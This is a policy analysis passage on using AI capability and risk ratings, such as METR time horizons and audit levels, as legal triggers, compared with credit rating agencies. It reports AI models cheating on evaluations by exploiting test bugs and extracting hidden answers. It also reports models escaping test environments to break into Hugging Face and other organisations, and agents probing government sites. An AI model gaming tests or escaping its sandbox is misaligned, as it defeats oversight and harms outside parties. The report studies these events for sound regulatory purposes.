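With a pass mark of 50 percent, all 12 companies would have failed. The study graded written commitments, not whether companies kept them, so a company could raise its score by rewriting its framework without changing its models. Its score would also stay the same if it released a much more dangerous model under the same framework. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index looks at practices beyond the frameworks, using 33 indicators in six domains, but it too grades companies on their safety practices rather than measuring what a particular model can do.

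*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company's word and examines the whole organisation, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. The levels are easy to misread as a scale of danger, but an audit's level does not depend on its findings. An AAL-2 audit, for example, could conclude that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

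Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to have more access to confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. A legislature could use the levels to specify which kind of audit a developer must undergo, then base the legal consequences on the audit's findings. If the consequences depended only on the level, a developer could satisfy the law by undergoing a thorough audit, even if the audit found serious problems.

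| Rating | What the rater does | What it rates | A main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Runs a model on tasks that people have timed | Capability | Few long tasks; how to score cheating |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Combines results from many benchmarks | Capability relative to other models | Scores have no outside anchor |
| UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges | Has a model attack a simulated network | Capability in one domain | Few attempts; real networks differ |
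| SaferAI's framework scores | Grades written commitments on 65 criteria | Risk management on paper | Practice may not match the document |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Grades companies on 33 indicators | Safety practice more broadly | Choice and weight of indicators |
| AI Assurance Levels | Classify an audit by access and by reliance on the company | Thoroughness of the audit | Two of the four levels are not yet feasible |

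### How wide the ranges are

METR publishes a confidence interval with each time horizon, and for recent models the intervals are very wide. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's early 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, so the upper end is more than 13 times the lower. In the same article, METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

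The ranges are wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. It needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite, which left little to set an upper limit. METR later estimated "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, but the interval was 8.5 to 55 hours, so 16 isn't a strict floor. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reported, and METR calls all measurements above that length unreliable with this suite.

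METR has also revised its estimates of models that hadn't changed. In January 2026 it re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new figures generally fell within the old intervals (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Either kind of revision could add or remove a legal duty for a developer near a threshold.

On 20 November 2026, METR published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models on work relevant to AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities kept growing exponentially,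 but models did worse where success takes judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

Longer tasks should narrow the intervals for the strongest models, but timing four people on a single 40-hour task takes 160 hours of skilled work. If a program can't score the task, someone has to judge the results, and developers can dispute that judgment too.

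### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same runs. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids as cheating. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

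METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, it lost all its data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate passed 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

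If a law is about useful skill, it seems right to count cheating as a failure, because a model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task. But finding a hidden weakness in a test environment also takes skill, and a law about cyberattacks might be meant to cover exactly that skill. The choice of scoring depends on the law's purpose, so the legislature or its agency would have to make it before the test. Afterwards, everyone would know which choice put the developer over the threshold.

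### A trigger at 24 hours

No law places extra duties on a model because its 50 percent time horizon is above 24 hours, but the intervals for Mythos Preview make it possible to work out how often such a rule would misclassify a model.

The calculation assumes that 8.5 to 55 hours is a 95 percent interval, that the uncertainty is normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, and that the interval describes how probable different true values are. A confidence interval supports that last reading only with further assumptions about which values were plausible before the test. The natural logarithms of 8.5 and 55 are 2.14 and 4.01, a difference of 1.87. A 95 percent interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 1.87 divided by 3.92, or about 0.48.

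The remaining choice is where to centre the distribution:

- Centred on 16 hours, METR's reported figure, the threshold of 24 hours lies 0.85 standard deviations above the centre. The chance that the true horizon exceeds 24 hours is about 20 percent.
- Centred on 21.6 hours, the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval, the threshold lies only 0.22 standard deviations above the centre. The chance is about 41 percent.

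With either centre, the model probably falls below the threshold, so a rule that followed the best estimate would exempt it. The chance that this exemption is wrong would be one in five with the first centre and two in five with the second. The test results are the same in both cases, and the difference comes from a statistical choice that few legislators would think to specify.

The law could instead assign the burden of proof, and that choice could matter as much as the threshold itself. If the duties applied only when the rater was 95 percent confident that a model exceeded 24 hours, the best estimate would have to reach about 53 hours, assuming the same spread. If they applied unless the rater was 95 percent confident that the model fell below 24 hours, they would begin at a best estimate of about 11 hours. If horizons double every four months, frontier models would take about nine months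 to get from 11 hours to 53.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, how METR scores cheating matters even more than the noise. When centred on METR's estimates, the same method gives about an 8 percent chance that the model's time horizon exceeds 24 hours if cheating counts as failure, and 73 percent if METR discards those runs. These percentages also don't account for uncertainty about whether the tasks resemble what lawmakers are worried about.

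### A threshold that fell inside the range

This problem has already arisen with a company's own threshold. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said its models hadn't reached that point, and it invited METR to examine the claim. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR investigated for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

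So the best estimate was right at the threshold, with wide uncertainty on both sides. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index as 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic document had put it at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released.

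METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't easily judge this, because before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

A rater may not be trying to answer the legal question. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks over ten business days, and said that the work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies. A law that used such a test as a trigger would rely on it for more than METR claimed.

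### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even a precise time horizon would describe only performance on METR's tasks, which are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR concedes part of this. Its human testers know as little about the task as a new employee would, so an experienced employee would often be faster. Models also do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic check scores it.

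Company data also suggest that agents have shorter time horizons on real work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded on 46 percent of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Their 50 percent horizon on these tasks would therefore be below four hours, well short of the 11.3 hours that METR's standard method gave GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do at work.

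He has a good point about office work, but it may not apply to dangerous capabilities. Breaking into a server has a clear goal, and the attacker can usually tell whether it worked, which makes it more like a benchmark task than like most research. A rating that overstates how much of a researcher's job a model can do could still be a fair guide to its hacking ability.

### Why use such ratings at all

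Training compute is easier to count, but METR's investigation of Anthropic is new evidence that it tracks danger only loosely. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with a lot of uncertainty. If METR is right, a regulator who watched only compute would have missed the speed-up.

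A noisy rating is also good enough for many models. The upper limit for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 350 minutes, so it would clearly fall below a 24-hour threshold. Errors are concentrated near the threshold, though the newest models are the most likely to be there.

A rater can sometimes reach a useful finding without a precise number. METR rejected all three of its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

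How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on what the rating triggers. A 41 percent chance that a model exceeds a danger threshold could reasonably count as "reason to suspect" a risk, which is all the EU's scientific panel needs to send the Commission an alert. The same estimate would be a poor basis for automatically suspending the model.

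## How far ratings trail what the systems do

A rating can be accurate on the day of the test but out of date by the time it takes legal effect. The direct evidence of this for AI is limited to METR's records of when it tested and published, and a few cases with known dates from 2025 and 2026. The evidence on why well-informed raters can still be slow comes from credit ratings, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

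### Where the time goes

Delay builds up over five steps. A rater gets access to the model, tests it and publishes the result. An official then decides what to do, and the developer complies.

Companies mostly decide how much access outside evaluators get. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that while states, the White House and Congress work out auditing requirements, groups such as METR see only what company policy allows. Arranging access also takes time, because for a model that isn't public, METR has to set up access controls and deal with an unfamiliar interface. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company and METR began preparing their joint assessment "earlier in the year". Infobae reports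 that the work itself began on 12 August.

Testing can be quick. METR first tries a model on a small set of practice tasks to find the software tools that suit it, then launches about 1,000 runs on the real test. In theory these take a day, but equipment breaks down, some tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. METR came close to that speed with Grok 4. In July 2025, Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that xAI had released the model the week before, and METR added a time horizon for it on 20 July.

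Publication often takes longer, because METR waits until a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026. METR published the result five to ten weeks later, on 8 May. Some models get no rating. In August, METR's tracker still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. A law that relied on these voluntary ratings would have had no rating to apply to those three models.

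Neither the EU AI Act nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act sets a deadline for the official's decision. Complying with an order to switch a model off can be immediate, but building a missing safeguard would take longer.

Raters also need time to build harder tests when models outgrow the old ones. On 8 May METR posted a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues published results with much longer tasks on 20 November, more than six months later. During that time, regulators enforcing a 24-hour threshold would have had no reliable way to tell which models were above it, however quickly METR ran its tests.

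### How old a rating gets

Suppose a law requires a new rating every P months, and each one takes L months to go from test to legal effect. A rating is L months old when it takes effect. It stays in force until the next one replaces it P months later, so its age ranges from L to L + P months, with an average of L + P/2.

When an annual rating takes three months to produce, the test results behind the current rating are between three and fifteen months old, with an average age of nine months. If the rater tests in January 2026 and the rating takes effect in April, a regulator in late March 2027 will still be relying on the January 2026 test. The FRONTIER Act's reports would be more current because they are due at least every six months. If each took a month to produce, the test results in the latest report would be between one and seven months old.

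When the interval between ratings is much longer than the time it takes to produce one, shortening the interval helps more than speeding up production. Cutting production from three months to one would reduce the maximum age of an annual rating from fifteen months to thirteen. Rating twice a year, with production still at three months, would reduce it to nine.

After a model is rated, it becomes more capable only if the developer updates it or users give it better tools. A rating's age therefore matters mainly when the rating covers a developer, because the developer will have newer models by the time the rating is old. Anthropic, for example, finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October, according to The Indian Express. A six-monthly report completed at the end of June would have covered none of the three as finished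 models, and it could have remained the latest report until the end of December.

Laws that use training-compute thresholds don't have to wait for a test, but those thresholds also become outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to exceed the EU's 2023 threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

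### How much changes during the delay

If a measured quantity doubles every T months, a delay of d months multiplies it by 2^(d/T).

For time horizons, the value of T is in dispute. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months, though METR noted that the pace might have quickened in 2024 to one doubling every three to five months. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a modelling mistake lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and those of older models by less, so the doubling time on that data is probably somewhat longer than 89 days. Four months is a reasonable middle value, and the table shows how much the results depend on it.

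| Delay | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 8 times | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 16 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 15 months | 32 times | 13.5 times | 4.4 times |
| 24 months | 256 times | 64 times | 10.8 times |

With a four-month doubling time, the annual rating in the earlier example would trail the best models by a factor of 4.8 at its average age and 13.5 at its oldest. The average factor over the year is about 5.7, which is higher than 4.8 because the gap grows fastest in the last few months.

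The formula assumes smooth growth, but progress may come in jumps. The newsletter post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts benchmark scores into time horizons and estimates that they doubled almost three times in the two months between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview. That would give Mythos Preview a time horizon of 87 hours, well above the 55 hours at the top of METR's interval, so the estimate is probably too high. Even with a smaller jump, systems could improve a lot during one six-month delay and very little during the next.

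The doubling time may also be getting shorter. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same amount, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and time horizons would increase eightfold during a six-month delay. A reporting interval fixed in a statute would stay the same even as the systems improved faster.

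Naam gives the best reason to expect ratings to trail by less than the four-month column suggests. He finds that on real research tasks inside OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If a law is about AI doing whole research jobs, his data are probably a better guide than the column to how far ratings would fall behind during a delay. They are less informative about hacking, where success is easier to check.

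These multiples don't measure danger. A model that can do tasks eight times longer might gain no ability to help with a weapon, while a small improvement might supply the one step an attacker was missing. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the absolute time horizons differed, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Nguyen and Fithian also found that equal multiples aren't equally hard to achieve, which is another reason for caution. The formula can estimate how far a rating has fallen behind on METR's scale, but a legislature would still need separate evidence about what happens at each point on that scale.

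### Four months at Anthropic

The best-documented delay concerns Anthropic's own threshold for AI research, which is two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had on 15 July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public text put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold.

Anthropic also wrote a private version, in which it was less certain. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall figure could plausibly have passed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

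METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The review came out 113 days after the date that the risk report described, and Anthropic had trained at least two more models by then. If time horizons double every four months, they would have grown by a factor of about 1.9 in that time.

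On the same day, METR published a much more current rating, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It described the company as it was in October, using data from unreleased models, and METR had finished the work only a week earlier. METR could do this because it had staff inside the company as the new models arrived. Estimates were changing quickly at the time. Zvi notes that about six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and with the newest models included it was about 1.9.

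Better access therefore shortened the delay. Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, according to Mother Jones. But better access didn't settle what would follow from METR's findings. When METR published, McCandlish said only that Anthropic would report "in the coming weeks" on where it stood against its own policy.

If a law had imposed duties at a factor of two, whether they applied would have depended on whose number counted and who had the burden of proof. Neither Anthropic's public statement nor the figure of 1.97 would have triggered the duties. A rule that applied whenever an outside rater found it plausible that the threshold had been crossed would have triggered them in November, for models that already existed in July.

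### What ratings stood before the attacks of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment while the company was testing how well they could hack. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) describe the incident in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. One of the models was already public and another was still in testing. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

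According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press accounts, the attack took place on 11–13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR published an outside investigation on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. Freedman and Hadfield say that the models were trying to get the answers to their test, but METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scoring worked.

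Two existing ratings were relevant, though no legal duty depended on either. In February, OpenAI had rated one of its models "High" for hacking ability for the first time. In June, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, so an outside rater had evidence of similar behaviour in an OpenAI model weeks before the attack.

The triggers in current laws and bills would probably not have stopped the attack even if they had been in force:

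- Under the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Obernolte introduced ten days after the attack ended, an IVO might have criticised the test environment in a routine report. The developer would then have had to say what it planned to do. An emergency order requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and the public accounts describe nothing close to one.
- In the EU, the scientific panel's lower bar, "reason to suspect" a concrete risk, would have been easier to meet. But the rules on general-purpose models became enforceable only in August, as Bertuzzi notes, and an alert would have led first to an investigation.
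- California's SB 53 relies on reports of critical safety incidents, which developers file after the event.

Anthropic's case took longer to become public. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. According to Freedman and Hadfield, a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and nobody noticed the break-ins at the time. Anadolu Agency's July report traces the misconfigured tests back to April, so Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July came up to about four months after the break-ins. One of the models was Opus 4.7, for which METR had no time horizon.

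Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have discovered these incidents if the companies had kept quiet, and that IVOs would fill the gap. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, but the first claim is hard to dispute for Anthropic's break-ins. Whether IVOs would fill the gap depends on what they do. A periodic test of the model's abilities would not have revealed a contractor's mistake. An IVO with a right to see the company's records could have found the break-ins, but only by looking through the logs, as Anthropic did.

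Other attacks also became public late. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes a series of attacks on business and government websites by AI agents during hacking tests. The Associated Press reported in late September that OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents probed US government sites over the summer. In such cases, the delay starts before any rater is involved, because someone first has to notice what the model did.

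### Ratings that came early

Developers have sometimes rated their own models before the evidence was complete. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use a computer to carry out tasks, as "High" in biology and chemistry and activated the associated safeguards. It did so even though it acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Transformer, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how OpenAI defines the level.

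*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google similarly found Gemini 2.5 Pro strong enough to pass its "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. Such a threshold includes a safety margin, so a company can start work on safeguards before a model reaches the level that would require them.

In 2026 OpenAI also acted early on hacking risk. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical". It assigned that level in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September, two days before it began to roll the model out.

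An annual outside rating could have missed both steps. If the rater had tested in January 2026 and the rating had taken effect in April, a regulator in September would still have been using a test from before OpenAI's first "High".

Developers can rate a model early because they can test it during training and act on a suspicion, without waiting for publication. But these ratings were OpenAI's and Google's own decisions, and no law required either company to err on the side of caution. The month OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent, Transformer reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without any safety information, and that testers had since got it to give detailed instructions for making nerve agents.

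An early rating also helps only if the safeguards it triggers cover what goes wrong. OpenAI's "High" rating in February came five months before the attack on Hugging Face, but the models still got out of their test environment.

### Why credit rating agencies are slow

Credit ratings have a much longer record. The agencies rated the energy company Enron investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, still had ratings in the A range when it filed on 15 September 2008.

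People remember the cases the agencies missed, so two famous failures don't show how slow the agencies usually are. Altman and Rijken (2005) measured the delay more systematically in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability*. They compared Standard & Poor's (S&P) ratings of 1,629 borrowers from 1981 to 2001 with statistical models that predict default from six variables, such as a company's stock-market value relative to its debts. Each quarter they ranked the companies by model score and divided them into grades, so that each grade held as many companies as the matching S&P grade. They then looked at how the model ratings had changed around the time S&P changed a rating.

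S&P lagged the models by about half a year on downgrades and three quarters of a year on upgrades, measured from when a model's rating had made half of its total move.

Most of the delay came from a policy of rating "through the cycle", in which an agency tries to judge a company's lasting ability to repay and ignores changes it expects to be temporary, such as a bad year in a recession. A "point in time" rating reflects the company's current condition, including temporary problems.

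Agencies also adjust their ratings reluctantly. Altman and Rijken could best reproduce S&P's behaviour by assuming that it ignored changes in credit quality of less than 1.8 notches and, when changes were larger, moved a rating only 70 percent of the way down or 60 percent of the way up. If a company's credit quality fell by three notches, for example, its rating dropped by about two. The rest of the drop tended to follow later, so one downgrade is a sign that another may be coming.

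For downgrades, ignoring temporary changes added about 0.4 years of delay, and the reluctance to adjust ratings added another 0.3. The agency made up about 0.2 years by reacting to bad news faster than the public data alone would predict, perhaps because analysts watch troubled companies closely. The net effect is the half-year delay. Better information had already shortened the delay, so more of it would not have removed the rest while the policy stayed the same.

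#### What the delay costs

Altman and Rijken scored each set of ratings from 0, for ratings no better than chance, to 100, for perfect prediction of defaults. For defaults within one year, the agency's ratings scored six points lower than those of a model that used both temporary and lasting changes. Ignoring temporary changes lowered the agency's score by four points and adjusting slowly lowered it by four more, while the agency's better information raised it by two. Over six years the agency's ratings scored about one point higher than the model's, but that difference is smaller than its standard error. So the policy clearly made ratings worse at predicting near-term defaults, and there is little evidence that it made them better over the long run.

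Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher also found in *Rating Through-the-Cycle* that through-the-cycle ratings predict future defaults less well. These ratings are more stable at first, but because agencies delay changes, they are prone to sudden large downgrades later. Testing borrowers against a harsher crisis reduced that problem by about half, though it didn't stop agencies from delaying changes at their own discretion.

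These comparisons may overstate how late agencies warn investors. Altman and Rijken left out "outlooks" and "watchlists", which agencies use to announce that a rating may soon change. Other researchers have found that agencies predict defaults significantly better when these are included. Investors can act on a watchlist notice, but a legal trigger that refers only to the letter grade doesn't take effect until the grade changes.

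#### The agencies' defence

The agencies reply that their customers want stable ratings. A rating change can force investors to trade, which costs money, and that money is wasted if the agency reverses a downgrade a few months later. Altman and Rijken summarise the agencies' concern for their reputation as "better to be late and right, than fast and wrong". They also note that slower downgrades can benefit the public, since prompt ones during a crisis could force banks and investors to sell in a hurry.

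In January 2002, weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Moody's considered changing ratings faster and in larger steps. It consulted investors, companies and financial authorities, repeatedly heard that investors valued the existing stability, and kept its policy. Surveys have found the opposite preference. In one from 1998, 70 percent of investors wanted ratings to reflect recent changes in default risk even if those changes were likely to reverse within a year. Investors probably want ratings to be both stable and current, and their answers may depend on whether they are asked about late warnings or about having to sell.

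The policy keeps ratings much more stable. In a given quarter S&P changed 5.6 percent of its ratings, while a model focused on defaults within one year would have changed about 40 percent, roughly seven times as many. A companion paper, *The Impact of the Rating Agencies' Through-the-cycle Methodology on Rating Dynamics* (Altman and Rijken, 2005), puts the reduction at a factor of only 3.5, so it is clearer that the policy reduces rating changes than by how much.

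When Altman and Rijken averaged the agency's grade with a model's, the average predicted defaults better than either grade did alone. The model's grade changed sooner, while the agency's was based on better information.

#### Does the defence carry over to AI?

AI raters have some of the same reasons to wait. METR also puts accuracy ahead of speed, publishing only estimates it can stand behind. With intervals as wide as METR's, a rater that announced every change in its best estimate would often have to take it back, so a rater could sensibly ignore small changes that might be noise.

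The case for looking through the cycle is weaker for frontier AI than for credit. A company that has a bad year may recover, so an agency that ignores the bad year will often be right. Frontier AI capabilities, however, have mostly gone up. If a developer's best model can do something dangerous now, its best model a year later probably can too, so a rater that waits to see whether the change lasts is likely to lose time and learn little. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow by a factor of 2.8 during the same half-year delay that lowered the credit agencies' accuracy by six points.

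Risk ratings are different because safeguards can get better as well as worse. A developer might fix a weakness in a filter within days of a bad test, and users might find a way around the new filter a week later. A legal duty that began and ended with each change would be hard for the developer to comply with and for the regulator to enforce. A rater could reasonably wait to see whether a fix holds before improving a model's risk rating, while still reporting a new danger at once.

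## How payment and gaming change the rating

A timely rating can still be wrong if the rater or the developer profits from a better grade. Legal consequences make a better grade more valuable, so a rating may become less reliable once a legal duty depends on it. The strongest evidence comes from bond ratings and from pollution audits in India, and it applies to AI only by analogy. The direct evidence from AI covers who pays evaluators and who gives them access, but it can't yet show how a legal trigger affects ratings, because no licensed IVO has rated a frontier developer.

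### The regulatory licence

Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, asked whether an AAA rating differs from film critics' "two thumbs up", and how far legal rules had caused any difference. Film-goers can ignore a critic who is often wrong, but many investors can't do the same with a credit rating agency, because its grades legally determine which bonds they may hold.

Partnoy, a law professor, calls this kind of rule a "regulatory license". In a 2009 submission to the SEC, *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*, he compares it to a driver's licence, a permit to take part in a regulated activity. One of his examples is the SEC rule that money market funds may buy only highly rated bonds. A borrower that wants money from those funds needs a high rating, whatever anyone thinks of its accuracy. Partnoy therefore argues that rating agencies have moved from selling information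 to selling permits.

The usual reply is that agencies depend on their reputation, since nobody would pay for grades that investors don't believe. This argument holds when a borrower buys a rating to persuade investors to accept lower interest, but it is much weaker when the borrower would be shut out of the market without one, because then it has to pay even for a rating that nobody trusts.

The closest AI equivalent was the liability shield in early versions of California's SB 813. Suppose a certificate would have saved a developer $200 million in expected damages. The developer could sensibly have paid $10 million for it while believing the test was worthless, and would have preferred a lenient certifier to an accurate one. Under the final law, an audit is only evidence in court, so developers have much less reason to shop for a lenient auditor. The incentive under the FRONTIER Act falls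 between these two, because a good IVO report would spare the developer a corrective plan and perhaps a referral to the Secretary.

### When selling high grades pays better than checking

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) turns this argument into a mathematical model. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works.

A hundred companies want to borrow. Eighty are good, and a loan to each creates $5 of value. Twenty are bad, and a loan to each loses $10. The only rater can spend $1 per company to find out which are good, and it can charge a borrower the full value that a high rating creates. Investors know whether the rater checks.

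If the rater checks, it gives high ratings only to the 80 good companies. It earns 80 × $5 and spends $100 on checking, for a profit of $300. If it gives every company a high rating without checking, investors allow for the 20 bad loans and pay less for all the bonds. The rater's profit is then 80 × $5 minus 20 × $10, which is $200. So with no legal rule, the rater earns more by checking.

Now suppose a law lets banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, which makes each of those bonds worth $y more to them. A rater that checks can sell that advantage to 80 companies, but a rater that doesn't check can sell it to all 100.

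| Legal advantage of each high rating | Profit if the rater checks | Profit if it rates everyone highly |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $300 | $200 |
| $2 | $460 | $400 |
| $5 | $700 | $700 |
| $6 | $780 | $800 |

Above $5, the rater stops checking. Investors know the ratings contain no information, but they buy the bonds anyway because the legal advantage is worth more to them than the expected losses.

In general, the rater stops checking when the legal reward, y, is greater than L − C/b, where L is the loss on a bad loan, C is the cost of checking one company and b is the share of companies that are bad. In this example, the threshold is 10 − 1/0.2, or $5. If checking cost $1.50 per company, the threshold would fall to $2.50. Legal rewards are therefore most likely to corrupt ratings of things that are complex and expensive to assess, such as frontier models.

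In the full model, the rater also chooses how carefully to check. A modest legal advantage can then make ratings either more or less accurate. Accuracy can improve because it is now worth more to the rater to find good borrowers it would otherwise have missed. So in the model, a large enough legal advantage ruins the rating, but a smaller one may not.

The problem is worse for AI than for bonds. Bond investors bear the loss on a bad loan, so they pay less for bonds whose ratings are uninformative, which gives the rater some reason to check. If an AI model caused a catastrophe, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer, so their losses would not reduce what the developer would pay for a good rating. In the formula, L could be close to zero for the rater even if the harm were enormous, and then the rater would never gain from checking. Legal liability or mandatory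 insurance could raise L, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs broad immunity.

#### Ratings before and after the 1975 rules

The model's prediction fits what happened after the SEC tied brokers' capital to ratings in 1975. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) compared companies that received the same grade before and after the change. Those rated afterwards were more likely to default, especially the smaller, less visible ones. The published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, found that companies first rated Baa after the change were 19 percent more likely to fall to speculative grade than those first rated Baa before it. Baa, Moody's equivalent of BBB, is the lowest investment-grade range, where a generous rating had the most legal value.

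This is good evidence that ratings became more lenient, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the regulatory licence. The 1975 rules also protected the approved agencies from new competitors, and the agencies had begun charging borrowers instead of investors only a few years earlier. Either change could have lowered standards too.

### Whether more raters would help

Supporters of IVOs expect competition to improve their methods. Credit ratings offer a way to test this, because Moody's and S&P dominated the market until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor.

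*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines how the two older agencies' ratings changed as Fitch grew. Their grades rose, predicted default less accurately, and matched bond yields less closely. A bond's yield is the return that investors demand for holding it, so the weaker match suggests that investors and agencies increasingly disagreed about which borrowers were risky. One explanation is that a borrower that disliked its grade from Moody's could now threaten to go to Fitch.

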